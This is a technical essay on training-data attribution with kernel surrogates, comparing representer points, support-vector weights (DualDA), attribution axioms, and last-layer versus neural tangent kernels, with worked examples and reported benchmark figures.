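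In plain gradient descent, every update to a class's weights is the Gram matrix times a vector of errors, so it has no component in the matrix's null space. Any null-space component in the starting weights therefore remains after training. Starting the weights at zero avoids this, but random starting weights leave a random component that can change which examples rank highest. Optimisers that rescale each weight separately can also add a null-space component.

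The surrogate is fit to the training labels, so the network influences it only through the kernel. The surrogate may correctly classify a test image that the network gets wrong, and it then explains a prediction the network didn't make.

### Support-vector weights

Yolcu, Weckbecker and colleagues (2024), in *DualXDA*, replace the last layer with a support vector machine, a linear classifier that tries to separate the classes by a wide margin. They call the resulting weights DualDA. The machine minimises

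$$\frac{1}{2}\lVert W \rVert^2 + M \sum_{i=1}^{n} \xi_i$$

where $\xi_i$ is the amount by which the logit for example $i$'s label fails to beat the best other logit by at least 1. If the label wins by more than 1, both $\xi_i$ and the example's weights are exactly zero. The remaining examples are the support vectors. Each has a positive weight of at most $M$ for its own class and negative weights for other classes, and these add up to zero.

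A softmax classifier never assigns a probability of exactly 1, so its label-fitted weights never reach zero. The support vector machine, however, can give an example zero weight. In a two-class version of the three-example model, A and C must score at least 1 and B at most −1. With $M$ at 3 or higher, the solution is $\theta = (2, -1)$, and the weights of A, B and C are 0, −3 and 2. A's weight is zero because it scores 2, above the required 1.

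Some theory supports the choice of classifier. Gradient descent tends towards wide margins in several kinds of model, and under certain conditions a neural network converges to a kernel support vector machine. Yolcu and colleagues also compared their surrogate's last-layer weights, logits and predictions with the original network's, and found high similarity overall, about as high as for representer points.

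DualDA is also provably linked to the penalised weights. For any example not exactly on the margin, it gives the same score, up to a constant factor, as representer points and influence functions computed with the support vector machine's own loss. But when the classes are cleanly separable and $M$ is large, every support vector sits exactly on the margin, as B and C do above. The equivalence then covers only examples with zero weight, which a user would not see.

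$M$ also controls how many examples get a weight. A small $M$ puts only a small penalty on falling short of the margin, so most examples fall inside it. A large $M$ increases the penalty, which leaves fewer support vectors. On Animals with Attributes 2, a set of about 37,000 animal photographs, with a ResNet-50 and $M = 0.1$, 0.1% of the training images (fewer than 40) accounted for all the positive contributions. The negative contributions were about equally concentrated.

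Yolcu and colleagues report that DualDA is up to 4,100,000 times faster than the original influence functions, and the abstract of the 2025 journal version, *Sparse, Efficient and Explainable Data Attribution with DualXDA*, repeats the figure. They ran each method on up to 2,000 test images from each of three datasets. The slowest was LiSSA, an iterative approximation for influence functions, which they restricted to the last layer and ran for as many iterations as there were training examples. LiSSA took 35 minutes for one animal photograph, while DualDA took 0.2 to 4 milliseconds per image across the datasets. The largest speed-up was on CIFAR-10. DualDA was between 4,000 and 11,000 times faster than the most efficient version of influence functions.

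These ratios leave out the one-off work of fitting the support vector machine. An earlier version of the paper, which called the method DualView, reports that on CIFAR-10 the fit took about 42 seconds and each explanation then took 0.003 seconds. Influence functions needed no preparation but took 785 seconds per explanation. Including the fit, DualView was about 19 times faster than influence functions for a single explanation and about 33,000 times faster for 2,000. Representer points took 65 seconds to fit and also 0.003 seconds per explanation, so the very large ratios are not specific to support-vector weights.

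One of the quality tests checks whether the five highest-ranked training images have the class that the network predicted. DualDA gets a perfect score, but the label fixes the sign of each contribution in these networks, as it does for label-fitted representer values. DualDA therefore passes automatically if at least five support vectors of the predicted class have some similarity to the test image.

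XDA, the other half of DualXDA, traces each contribution back to pixels. In one photograph that a VGG-16 correctly classified as a wolf, the eyes and snout lowered the wolf score. The training images with the most negative contributions were foxes, and the pixel maps highlighted their eyes and snouts too. A pixel map of the test image alone would have shown the lowered score, but not that foxes were the likely reason.

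### What the axioms settle

Tsai and colleagues approach the choice from the other end, by asking what properties any score should have. Write $\phi(i \to x)$ for the score of training example $i$ in explaining the output for input $x$. They propose six axioms:

| Axiom | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Efficiency | The scores of all training examples add up to the output. |
| Self-explanation | An example with a score of zero for itself has a score of zero for every input. |
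| Symmetric zero | If two examples have non-zero scores for themselves, and one has a score of zero for the other, the reverse score is zero too. |
| Symmetric cycle | Around any cycle of training examples, the product of the scores is the same in both directions. |
| Continuity | A tiny change in the test input makes only a tiny change in the score. |
| Irreducibility | For any group of training examples, the table of their scores for one another has a determinant of at least zero. |

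Their theorem leaves efficiency aside. It states that a score satisfies the other five axioms exactly when

$$\phi(i \to x) = \alpha_i\, K(x_i, x)$$

for some weights $\alpha_i$ and some continuous positive-definite kernel $K$. Any such score is therefore an example weight times a similarity, like the representer value. If we want efficiency too, the network's output has to be a weighted sum of kernel comparisons with the training examples. When it isn't, we can only fit the closest such sum.

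The theorem gives a common form to methods that people had derived in different ways, but it doesn't determine which one to use. For example, the four rows of weights for A, B and C all have the product form and all add up to the output. The theorem also doesn't specify the kernel.

Self-explanation and continuity seem fairly mild to me. The cycle axiom is harder to defend. For three examples it requires

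$$\phi(1 \to 2)\,\phi(2 \to 3)\,\phi(3 \to 1) = \phi(3 \to 2)\,\phi(2 \to 1)\,\phi(1 \to 3)$$

Tsai and colleagues compare this axiom to a conservation law, in which the flow of explanation around a cycle doesn't depend on the path. But it isn't clear why someone who wants to know which photographs explain a prediction should care about products of scores around a cycle. The axiom mainly makes the scores symmetric once we divide out the example weights, and that symmetry is most of what the theorem concludes.

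Tsai and colleagues' treatment of TracIn suggests that multiplying a single weight by a single kernel value isn't essential. TracIn sums these products over several checkpoints, each with its own weights and kernel, and such a sum generally can't be rewritten as a single product. They still describe TracIn as a natural extension of their framework, and it had the best deletion score on one of their four datasets.

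Taken literally, the irreducibility axiom conflicts with the theorem, which allows any real weights. Applied to a single example, the axiom requires that the example's score for itself not be negative. This rules out negative weights for all examples with non-zero features, including every inhibitory example. B, for instance, violates the axiom because it has a weight of −0.75 and a similarity of 1 to itself, which gives a score of −0.75. Presumably the condition should apply to the kernel, after dividing out the weights.

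Whether efficiency is desirable depends on the question. It makes sense if we want to break an output into parts, but the effects of deleting examples have no reason to add up to the output. In the three-example model, the drops from deleting A, B and C add up to 0.85 instead of 1.25. Yet these effects also have the product form. The weights are 0.4, −1.2 and 1, and the similarities to the test point are 0.625, 0.125 and 0.75, which come from the kernel

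$$K(x_i, x_t) = f_i^\top (F^\top F + I)^{-1} f_t$$

where the rows of $F$ are the training features and $I$ is the identity matrix. The product form therefore fits both contributions and causal effects, at least in this simple model, and can't tell us which of the two a score measures.

### Can a short list stand for the whole sum?

People who use these methods usually look at the top few training images. Those images summarise a prediction fairly only if they account for much of the sum of contributions from all training examples. Engel and colleagues saw no case in which a few examples dominated, and they attribute this partly to cosine normalisation, which may spread similarity over the whole training set.

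Suppose a class has 5,000 training images with equal weights, and a test image has a cosine similarity of 1 to five of them and 0.9 to the rest. Those five then contribute about 0.11% of the class's positive sum. With the plain inner product instead, a few images with very long feature vectors could stand out more.

Yolcu and colleagues provide a rough check on the effect of normalisation by comparing two scores. GradDot is the inner product of the loss gradients for a training example and a test example, and GradCos is the cosine between them. GradDot concentrated much of its total on a few images, while GradCos was among the least concentrated methods. This difference probably overstates the effect of the cosine on a last-layer kernel, because a loss gradient contains the example's error as a factor, so dividing by the gradient's length also removes differences in example weight.

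DualDA produces short lists of training examples by design, and Yolcu and colleagues argue that simply trimming a long list doesn't work. They took representer points, kept as many of the largest weights per class as DualDA had support vectors, and set the rest to zero. The trimmed surrogate quickly stopped resembling the network. Its similarity was already low at the mildest level of trimming on two of the three datasets, and the loss was less severe on the third, CIFAR-10.

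I think this shows that the small terms matter in representer points, but not that we need a support vector machine to get short lists. The trimming left the surviving weights unchanged, and the null space lets us do much better if we adjust them too. Any 512 training images with linearly independent features can reproduce a ResNet-18's last layer exactly, apart from the constants, provided the features of all 50,000 images span all 512 dimensions. The same 512 images, about 1% of CIFAR-10, work for all ten classes. There are a huge number of such sets, and two of them may have no images in common. The length of the list depends largely on the rule for setting weights, so a short list isn't evidence that the network relied on only a few examples.

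Yolcu and colleagues also argue that short lists are easier for people to understand, which is a good reason to want one. In addition, they cite work by Ilyas and colleagues suggesting that only a small share of training examples really affects any one prediction. That result is about retraining on different subsets of the data, so it supports short lists of causes but doesn't imply that a sum should have few terms.

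A short list can also leave out what the user is looking for. Yolcu and colleagues added a small mark to some training images of one class, so that the network learned to use it as a shortcut, and then tested whether each method ranked the marked images highly. On MNIST's handwritten digits, DualDA failed with $M$ at 0.1, 0.001 and 0.00001, but got a perfect score with $M$ at 0.000000001, where far more images count as support vectors. The researchers could see which setting worked because they knew which images had the mark, but someone looking for an unknown shortcut wouldn't have that information.

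## How the last-layer kernel differs from the neural tangent kernel

The rules for setting example weights don't specify how to measure similarity. The last-layer kernel measures it using only a small part of the network, while the neural tangent kernel (NTK) uses every parameter. The NTK compares two inputs by how the network's outputs for them would change if the parameters changed slightly in the same way.

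### From a small training step to a kernel

Take a network with a single output $z(x;\theta)$, where the vector $\theta$ holds all the parameters. For a small change $\delta$ in the parameters,

$$z(x;\theta+\delta) \approx z(x;\theta) + \nabla_\theta z(x;\theta)\cdot\delta$$

The gradient $\nabla_\theta z$ has one entry per parameter. Now suppose $\delta$ is a single step of gradient descent on training example $x_i$, with step size $\eta$. By the chain rule, $\delta = -\eta\,\frac{\partial L_i}{\partial z_i}\,\nabla_\theta z(x_i;\theta)$, so the output for a test input $x_t$ changes by about

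$$-\eta\,\frac{\partial L_i}{\partial z_i}\;\nabla_\theta z(x_t;\theta)\cdot\nabla_\theta z(x_i;\theta)$$

The inner product of the two gradients is the NTK:

$$K(x,x') = \nabla_\theta z(x;\theta)\cdot\nabla_\theta z(x';\theta)$$

A large positive NTK value means that training on one input pushes the output for the other strongly in the same direction, while a negative value means it pushes that output the opposite way. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) adds that the table of NTK values on the training set controls how fast the training errors shrink. If that table is positive definite, then for any pattern of training errors, some small parameter change can correct it.

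### The last-layer kernel as one part of the NTK

The output is $z = w\cdot f(x)$, where $w$ holds the last layer's weights. Its gradient with respect to $w$ is just $f(x)$. The full gradient consists of this piece followed by the gradient with respect to all earlier layers, and the inner product of two such vectors is the sum of the inner products of their pieces:

$$K(x,x') = f(x)\cdot f(x') + E(x,x')$$

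A trainable bias in the last layer adds 1 to the first term. *Efficient kernel surrogates for neural network-based regression* uses this decomposition to treat the last-layer kernel as a rough approximation to the NTK that omits $E$.

To see what $E$ contains, write $J(x)$ for the matrix of derivatives of the features with respect to the earlier layers' parameters, with one row per feature. The chain rule gives

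$$E(x,x') = w^\top J(x)\,J(x')^\top w$$

The output weights $w$ appear in $E$ but not in the last-layer kernel. A feature with an output weight of zero has no effect on the output and contributes nothing to $E$, but it still contributes fully to the last-layer kernel.

With $C$ classes there are $C$ logits, each with its own gradient, so comparing two inputs yields a $C \times C$ table with the entries $\nabla_\theta z_c(x)\cdot\nabla_\theta z_{c'}(x')$. The logit $z_c$ uses only row $c$ of the weight matrix $W$. Its derivative with respect to that row is $f(x)$, and its derivative with respect to any other row is zero. The last-layer part of the entry is therefore $f(x)\cdot f(x')$ when $c = c'$ and zero otherwise:

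$$K(x,x') = \big(f(x)\cdot f(x')\big)\,I_C + W J(x)\,J(x')^\top W^\top$$

where $I_C$ is the $C \times C$ identity matrix. The last layer's block repeats a single number down the diagonal, which is why one last-layer kernel can serve every class. The second term usually differs between classes and links them to each other. A parameter change in the lower layers that raises the "dog" logit for one photograph may also raise the "horse" logit for another, because both logits use the same features.

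How much each part contributes depends on the scale of the weights. Suppose we multiply the incoming weights of one ReLU unit in the last hidden layer by 10 and divide its outgoing weights by 10. The network's outputs stay the same, but the unit's contribution to the last-layer kernel grows 100-fold, while the contribution of its incoming weights to the NTK shrinks 100-fold. Both kernels therefore depend on the particular weights as well as on the function the network computes.

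### Two inputs that the last layer can't tell apart

Suppose a network has two inputs, two ReLU units and no bias terms. Each unit receives a different input with weight 1, and the output is the sum of the two units. The inputs $(1,-1)$ and $(1,-5)$ both have the features $(1,0)$, since the ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Their cosine similarity under the last-layer kernel is therefore 1.

The NTK also includes the gradient with respect to the units' incoming weights. For an active unit with output weight 1, that gradient is the input itself, and for an inactive unit it is zero. Only the first unit is active here, so the full gradients are:

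| Input | Output weights | Incoming weights, unit 1 | Incoming weights, unit 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(1,-1)$ | $(1, 0)$ | $(1,-1)$ | $(0, 0)$ |
| $(1,-5)$ | $(1, 0)$ | $(1,-5)$ | $(0, 0)$ |

The NTK is $1 + 2 = 3$ for the first input with itself, $1 + 6 = 7$ for the first with the second, and $1 + 26 = 27$ for the second with itself. The cosine is $7/\sqrt{3 \cdot 27} = 7/9$, or about 0.78.

The network outputs 1 for both inputs, so the last-layer kernel loses no information about the current prediction, but it does lose the difference in how training on each input would change the network. A third input, $(2,1)$, activates both units and has features $(2,1)$. Its last-layer similarity to each of the other inputs is 2, but its NTK value is 3 with $(1,-1)$ and −1 with $(1,-5)$. A small training step on $(1,-1)$ that raises its output therefore also raises the output for $(2,1)$, while a small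 step on $(1,-5)$ that raises its output lowers the output for $(2,1)$.

### The fixed kernel and the trained kernel

The best-known theorems about the NTK concern infinitely wide networks. Jacot and colleagues introduced the kernel in 2018 and showed that, with random starting weights and suitable scaling, the NTK of such a network has a fixed value that doesn't change during training. The expansion in the parameters then holds throughout training, and the fully trained network is a kernel machine with a known kernel.

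This guarantee depends on many conditions. *Issues with Neural Tangent Kernel Approach to Neural Networks* (2025) lists independently drawn starting weights, extra scaling factors, an infinitesimal step size, unlimited training time, and parameters that hardly move from their starting values. Theorists can relax the infinite-width assumption by adding corrections. *Finite-Width Neural Tangent Kernels from Feynman Diagrams* (2025), for example, expands the behaviour of a network of width $n$ in powers of $1/n$, starting from the fixed kernel.

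The fixed kernel can't reflect learned features, which is a more serious limitation for explanation. *Kernel Reboot* (2026) notes that this can also make the kernel predict much worse than an ordinary network.

The gradients can instead be computed at the trained parameters of an ordinary network, which gives a kernel that does reflect learning. *Learning the Geometry of Materials Space with Trained Neural Tangent Kernels* (2026) used the trained NTK as a distance between materials and found that many related materials were close together despite having very different compositions.

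But the trained kernel comes with a much weaker guarantee. It describes what the next small change in the parameters would do, not what earlier training steps did. Accounting for those steps requires the kernel at each one. If each step is small enough, adding up their effects recovers the whole change in the output. Engel and colleagues cite work on this by Domingos and by Bell and colleagues. As with TracIn, though, the sum generally can't be rewritten using only the final kernel and a single weight for each example.

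### Trace, pseudo and projected versions

For $n$ training examples and $C$ classes, the full NTK is an $nC \times nC$ matrix. On CIFAR-10, it has 250 billion entries and takes up about a terabyte at four bytes each. Engel and colleagues therefore use approximations with one number per pair of examples, which take up about 10 gigabytes.

Their main proposal, the trace NTK, compares each logit's gradient with the gradient of the same logit for the other input, adds up the results, and normalises:

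$$K_{\mathrm{tr}}(x,x') = \frac{\sum_{c} \nabla_\theta z_c(x)\cdot\nabla_\theta z_c(x')}{\sqrt{\sum_{c} \lVert\nabla_\theta z_c(x)\rVert^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{c} \lVert\nabla_\theta z_c(x')\rVert^2}}$$

This ignores the links between different classes, and it still needs a separate gradient for every class. The pseudo-NTK, which Mohamadi and Sutherland proposed in 2022, adds the logits first and so needs only one gradient per example:

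$$K_{\mathrm{ps}}(x,x') = \frac{1}{C}\,\Big(\nabla_\theta \sum_{c} z_c(x)\Big)\cdot\Big(\nabla_\theta \sum_{c} z_c(x')\Big)$$

Mohamadi and Sutherland showed that the pseudo-NTK, repeated down the diagonal, approaches the full NTK as the network gets wider. Their bound on the error, which holds for fully connected ReLU networks with random weights, shrinks like one over the square root of the width.

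The pseudo-NTK may have a weakness after training, because the sum of the logits can change without affecting the prediction. At the stationary point in the representer theorem, each example's weights sum to zero across the classes, so the rows of $W$ do too. The sum of the logits is then the same for every input, its gradient with respect to the earlier layers is zero, and the pseudo-NTK reduces to the last-layer kernel. Real networks may end training far from this point. In the yellow-square experiment, a version of the pseudo-NTK detected tampered images almost perfectly while the last-layer kernel failed, so the earlier layers must have contributed.

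Both kernels also have projected versions, which are computed from shortened gradients. Engel and colleagues multiply each gradient by a random matrix, which reduces it from millions of entries to 10,240. Random projections roughly preserve inner products, and at this length the typical error in a cosine is on the order of 0.01. For a ResNet-18, the shortened gradients of all CIFAR-10 training images take up about 2 gigabytes per logit.

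The table gives the number of multiplications, excluding those in the passes through the network. Here $p$ is the number of parameters, $q$ is the projected length and $d$ is the number of features. Engel and colleagues report the times for a single A100 graphics processor. BERT-base is a language model that they fine-tuned to judge whether sentences are grammatical.

| Kernel | Multiplications | ResNet-18 | BERT-base | Yellow-square network |
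|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full NTK | $n^2C^2p$ | – | – | – |
| Trace | $n^2Cp$ | 389 hours | 1,200 hours | 50 hours |
| Projected trace | $n^2Cq + nCqp$ | 1.12 hours | 22 minutes | 9.3 minutes |
| Pseudo | $n^2p$ | – | – | – |
| Projected pseudo | $n^2q + nqp$ | 7.4 minutes | 12 minutes | 1 minute |
| Last-layer | $n^2d$ | – | – | – |

The difference in running time between the two projected versions is about what the formulas predict. The trace version takes about nine times as long as the other on the two networks with ten classes, and a little under twice as long on BERT-base, which has two classes.

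For ResNet-18, the projected trace NTK was almost 350 times faster to compute than the full trace NTK, but the formulas predict a factor of only about five. The rest presumably comes from software and memory use. The projected versions ran on an efficient existing library, whereas Engel and colleagues now consider their own layer-by-layer code for the trace NTK sub-optimal. That code can't be the whole reason, because the yellow-square experiment didn't use it and still showed a factor of more than 300. The figure of 389 hours is therefore a poor guide to how long the trace NTK has to take.

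Engel and colleagues recommend the projected trace NTK when there are few classes. With many classes, they think the projected pseudo-NTK may be the only feasible choice.

### How well the last-layer kernel predicts

If the last-layer kernel predicted about as well as the NTK, there would be little reason to compute the larger kernel in many applications. Qadeer and colleagues tested this on regression, where a model has to reproduce a smooth function from its values at evenly spaced points, and on logistic regression, where it has to separate two classes of points on a grid. For both problems, they took kernels from networks at various stages of training and used each kernel to fit a new kernel machine to the labels.

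On the training points, the NTK can't do worse. Every function that the last-layer kernel can produce is also available to the NTK, which could simply ignore the extra gradient entries. The harder question is how the two compare on test points. For regression, write $e_{\mathrm{LL}}$ and $e_{\mathrm{NTK}}$ for the two test errors. Qadeer and colleagues prove that

$$\frac{e_{\mathrm{NTK}}}{\sqrt{2\tau}} \;\le\; e_{\mathrm{LL}} \;\le\; \frac{\sqrt{2\tau}}{1-\beta}\,e_{\mathrm{NTK}}$$

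Here $\tau$ is the number of test intervals per training interval, and $\beta$ is the size of the NTK's fit on the training points divided by the size of the target function there. The proof assumes that both models' errors only rise or only fall between neighbouring training points. A second version assumes instead that the errors can't change too steeply, and adds a term that shrinks as the training points get closer together.

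The upper bound is too loose to show that the kernels perform similarly. Suppose the NTK fits the training points with a relative error of 1%. Then $\beta$ is 0.99995 and $1/(1-\beta)$ is about 20,000, so the bound allows the last-layer model a training error 200 times as large as the target function. But a least-squares fit can't have a training error larger than the target, because predicting zero everywhere would already give an error of that size. The bound is never tighter than this limit, because the NTK's relative training error is $\sqrt{1-\beta^2}$, and dividing it by $1-\beta$ never gives less than 1.

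For logistic regression, the corresponding constants are $\tau_1\tau_2$ and $\tau_1\tau_2\omega$, where $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$ play the role of $\tau$ along the two sides of the grid. The factor $\omega$ depends on the largest gap between the two fitted models at any training point, so we can only compute it after fitting both. A version for functions of limited steepness has additional exponential factors, but its printed constants omit the $\tau_1\tau_2$ that the supporting lemma requires.

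The proofs usefully show that smoothness matters. The NTK contains the derivative of the activation function. For ReLU, that derivative jumps from 0 to 1, so some of the NTK's gradient entries jump when the input changes slightly, whereas the last-layer features have kinks but no jumps. With tanh, a smooth S-shaped activation, both kernels are smooth.

### Tests on small networks and on GPT-2

The experiments provide better evidence than the bounds. For regression, Qadeer and colleagues trained 100 networks on each of three functions, with three hidden layers of 128 tanh units, 201 training points and 601 test points. The two kernels had similar test errors, both far lower than the network's, and doubling the width didn't change this. With ReLU instead of tanh, the NTK had the largest errors, and the last-layer kernel was only slightly better than the network. Qadeer and colleagues attribute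 the NTK's errors to overfitting, since it has many parameters and its functions can jump between training points.

Fitting the last layer directly on the features gives the same model in exact arithmetic as computing the kernel first. In experiments, however, direct fitting cut the test errors by several orders of magnitude, because building the kernel matrix amplifies rounding errors. Direct fitting isn't practical for the neural tangent kernel, because its gradient vectors are too long.

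The logistic regression tests used two curved class boundaries and gave similar results. With tanh, the NTK usually did a little better than the last-layer kernel, and both did much better than the network. However, Qadeer and colleagues stopped training each network once it classified 85% of the training points correctly, or after 4,000 passes through the data. Stopping that early leaves plenty of room for a refitted last layer to improve on the network.

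The NTK had a clearer lead with a small convolutional network on pairs of classes from CIFAR-10 and from a set of clothing images. Over 33 runs, the NTK came close to the network's final accuracy early in training. The last-layer kernel got there later, though still before the network. In another test, the kernels were used to weight the terms in the loss of a network that solves a fluid equation. The average error was 3.1% with the last-layer kernel, 6.3% with the NTK and 9.2% with fixed weights. Training took 2.3 hours with the last-layer kernel and 6.1 hours with the NTK. The errors varied widely between starting conditions, with standard deviations of 4 to 8 percentage points.

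The 2024 revision of the paper also includes a demonstration on GPT-2, a language model from 2019, and on the 7-billion-parameter versions of Falcon and Llama-2. The task was to classify 359 tweets as positive or negative. For GPT-2, training only a new last layer gave a test accuracy of 85.9%, against 86.7% for fine-tuning every parameter, and each pass through the data took 3.7 seconds instead of 12.7. For Falcon and Llama-2, training only the last layer was about three percentage points less accurate than fine-tuning every parameter. These results support retraining the last layer as a way to adapt a model with less computation. They don't compare the two kernels, because Qadeer and colleagues didn't compute an NTK for the language models.

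*Training NTK to Generalize with KARE* (2025) cites a growing number of experiments in which the trained NTK often predicts better than the network it comes from. The ReLU results show that this isn't always so.

### Equal test error with different contributions

Together, the tests by Qadeer and colleagues support the claim that the last-layer kernel's test error is often only marginally higher than the NTK's, and sometimes lower. But a kernel can predict well without explaining the network correctly. In the tanh experiments, both kernel machines had much lower test error than the network, so they must have disagreed with it on many inputs, which makes them poor surrogates for it despite their better predictions.

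Two kernel machines can make the same prediction on every input but attribute those predictions to the training examples differently. As an example, we use the earlier network with two ReLU units and a training set of two points, $(1,-1)$ and $(1,-5)$, both with the label 1. We fit one kernel machine with each kernel, using squared error and no penalty.

With the last-layer kernel, any two weights that add up to 1 fit the labels. The pair with the smallest sum of squares is 0.5 and 0.5. With the NTK, only one pair works, 0.625 and −0.125. For the test input $(2,1)$, the contributions are then:

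| Kernel | Contribution of $(1,-1)$ | Contribution of $(1,-5)$ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last-layer | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| NTK | 1.875 | 0.125 | 2 |

The two models' outputs also match for all other inputs, because both return the first input number, or zero if it is negative. But the training examples get equal credit in one model, while the first example gets nearly all of it in the other.

This means that someone choosing a kernel for explanation needs evidence about the contributions themselves, though it doesn't make the NTK's split the correct one. Engel and colleagues took example test images and compared, by eye, the training images that each kernel ranked as most similar. They judged the trace NTK's top-ranked images more relevant to what the test images showed, and they suspect that the last-layer features have lost most of the differences within a class.

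### What the earlier layers add to uncertainty estimates

Two papers from 2026 compare the kernels on a different task, estimating how unsure a trained network should be about an input. Both treat the parameters as uncertain and ask how much the output could still vary after the model has seen the training data. For a kernel $k$, the remaining variance at $x$ is

$$k(x,x) - k(x,X)\,\big(k(X,X)+\sigma^2 I\big)^{-1}k(X,x)$$

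where $X$ is the list of training inputs and $\sigma^2$ is the amount of noise in the labels.

In the two-unit network, the two kernels can give very different variances. Suppose the only training example is at $(1,-1)$, with no noise. At $(1,-5)$, the last-layer kernel gives a variance of $1 - 1 = 0$, as if that input were also in the training data, while the NTK gives $27 - 49/3$, or about 10.7.

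Calvo-Ordoñez, Plenk and colleagues (2026), in *Richer Bayesian Last Layers with Subsampled NTK Features*, argue that last-layer methods underestimate uncertainty for this reason. They correct the last-layer kernel by finding the matrix $A$ for which $A f(x)$ best predicts the gradient with respect to the earlier layers. The kernel then becomes

$$f(x)^\top (I + A^\top A)\, f(x')$$

This correction provably never lowers the variance. In the hardest version of a decision task where the best reward is rare, it cut the losses from poor choices by more than half. It also helped a CIFAR-10 network recognise photographs of house numbers as unfamiliar, raising the detection score from 0.88 to 0.91, where 1 is perfect.

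*Is the Last Layer Sufficient for Uncertainty Quantification?*, by Wilson and colleagues, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. They compared the last layer with the full network on image classifiers up to a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs, and found that neither was consistently better. On GPT-2, fine-tuned to classify film reviews, the uncertainty estimates separated right from wrong answers with a score of 0.842 for the full network and 0.823 for the last layer, a difference within the variation between runs. Using only the last layer took 0.26 hours, compared with 2.55 for the full network, and less than a third of the memory.

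Their theory covers networks with random weights, where the NTK fits better than the last-layer kernel when the training examples far outnumber the units in each layer. In their experiments on small networks, the NTK lost this advantage during training, and the last-layer kernel fit better by the end.

The two papers' results may differ partly because they come from different measures. A score for separating right from wrong answers depends only on how the estimates rank the inputs, so an error in the estimates' overall scale would not change it. But Wilson and colleagues also found the last layer competitive on nine regression datasets, where scale matters. And Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues mostly compare the plain last layer with their corrected version, not with the full NTK.

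The correction is also only a partial substitute for the NTK, because the corrected kernel still computes everything from $f(x)$. It can change how much each direction in the feature space counts, and therefore the ranking of training examples, but it cannot distinguish two inputs with identical features. For the two-unit network, it would still treat $(1,-1)$ and $(1,-5)$ as the same input.

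## How closely kernel surrogates follow the network

A surrogate's contributions explain the network only as far as the surrogate's outputs follow the network's. Yeh and colleagues checked how closely they do so for the last-layer kernel in 2018. Most of the later evidence comes from a paper that Engel and colleagues published at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2024. An earlier version circulated in 2023 as *Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks via Pseudo Neural Tangent Kernel Surrogate*.

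### The near-perfect correlation of 2018

Yeh and colleagues computed probabilities for CIFAR-10 images from the weighted sums of their refitted VGG-16 layer and compared them with the actual ones. They used the Pearson correlation, which for paired values $a_i$ and $b_i$ with averages $\bar a$ and $\bar b$ is

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (a_i - \bar a)(b_i - \bar b)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i - \bar a)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (b_i - \bar b)^2}}$$

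The Pearson correlation between the surrogate's outputs and the network's equals 1 when the pairs lie exactly on a rising straight line. Yeh and colleagues report a value of almost 1 on both training and test images.

This is a weak test, because the refitted layer uses the network's features and is trained to reproduce its outputs. The network's own matrix $W$ is one of the candidates and would match those outputs perfectly, so only the penalty keeps the fit away from it. A high correlation mainly shows that the penalty was weak and that the solver had converged. The paper's notation also does not make clear whether the "actual output" comes from the original network or from the refitted layer. If it comes from the refitted layer, the theorem guarantees that the sum matches it at a stationary point, so the test checks only whether the solver converged.

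Pearson correlation also tends to be high when two classifiers are both accurate. In Yeh and colleagues' plot, most points sit at the two ends of the line, near 0 and 1. Engel and colleagues explain why this matters with a thought experiment in which two models each output 0 or 1, with a little random noise, and make mistakes independently. Because both models are usually right, their outputs form one cluster near (0, 0) and another near (1, 1), and these clusters pull the correlation towards 1. If both models are right 99% of the time, the correlation is about 0.96, even though their outputs are related only through the right answer.

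### Rank correlation, accuracy and shared mistakes

Engel and colleagues therefore prefer Kendall's $\tau$, the rank correlation behind the figures for the yellow-square experiment. It takes every pair of test inputs and asks whether the network and the surrogate put them in the same order:

$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs in the same order} - \text{pairs in the opposite order}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

Suppose a two-class network and its surrogate give these probabilities to the correct class of four images:

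| Image | Network | Surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.40 | 0.55 |

The network and the surrogate put five of the six pairs in the same order. The exception is images 1 and 2, where the network is more confident about image 1 and the surrogate ranks image 2 higher. This gives $\tau = (5-1)/6$, or about 0.67. In the thought experiment with two independent models, $\tau$ is only about 0.5 because the order within each cluster is random.

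But $\tau$ also misses some differences, because it depends only on the order of the values. The network gets image 4 wrong and the surrogate gets it right, yet this doesn't affect $\tau$. A surrogate whose probabilities were all half the network's would still score 1. Engel and colleagues accept this because they can correct the surrogate's outputs afterwards. They use half of the test set to fit a straight line or an S-shaped curve from the surrogate's outputs to the network's, and check the fit on the other half. With a curve, though, the contributions no longer add up to the network's logit, but to a number that still has to go through the curve.

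$\tau$ also gives a pair of images with probabilities of 0.9999 and 0.9998 the same weight as a pair with 0.9 and 0.2. Engel and colleagues compute $\tau$ from the probability of the correct class, and their ResNet-18 classifies 93% of the test images correctly. About 87% of all pairs therefore contain two correctly classified images, often with probabilities close to 1. So $\tau$ largely measures whether the surrogate reproduces small differences in confidence between easy images.

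The difference in test accuracy between surrogate and network is a simpler measure, but it can be zero even when the two often disagree. If each misclassifies 70 of 1,000 images, with no errors in common, the difference is zero but they disagree on 140 images. A surrogate that is more accurate than the network isn't a good sign either. In the 2023 draft, a surrogate built from normalised TracIn gradients was over 99% accurate, 6.7 percentage points above the ResNet-18. It could do this because those gradients depend on the test image's true label.

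The rate of shared misclassifications is the number of inputs that the network and the surrogate assign to the same wrong class, divided by the number that at least one of them gets wrong. If the network makes 70 errors, the surrogate makes 72, and 60 of these are the same, the rate is 60/82, or about 0.73. The measure doesn't use the probabilities, and it depends on only a small part of the test set. A high rate is also easier to reach with two classes, because two models that misclassify the same input must then assign it to the same wrong class.

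### Results on ResNet-18 and BERT-base

Engel and colleagues took a ResNet-18 that another group had trained on CIFAR-10 and four fine-tuned copies of BERT-base. For each kernel they fitted a surrogate to the training labels with a standard stochastic gradient classifier, then compared it with the network on test data. The published results for the last-layer kernel and the trace NTK are:

| Network | Measure | Last-layer kernel | Trace NTK |
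|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Kendall's $\tau$ | 0.630 | 0.776 |
| BERT-base | Kendall's $\tau$ | 0.52 | 0.809 |
| BERT-base | Shared misclassifications | 0.91 | 0.67 |

On the ResNet-18, the last-layer surrogate orders about 81.5% of pairs as the network does, clearly fewer than the trace NTK surrogate's roughly 89%. The gap is wider on BERT-base, where the figures are 76% and 90%.

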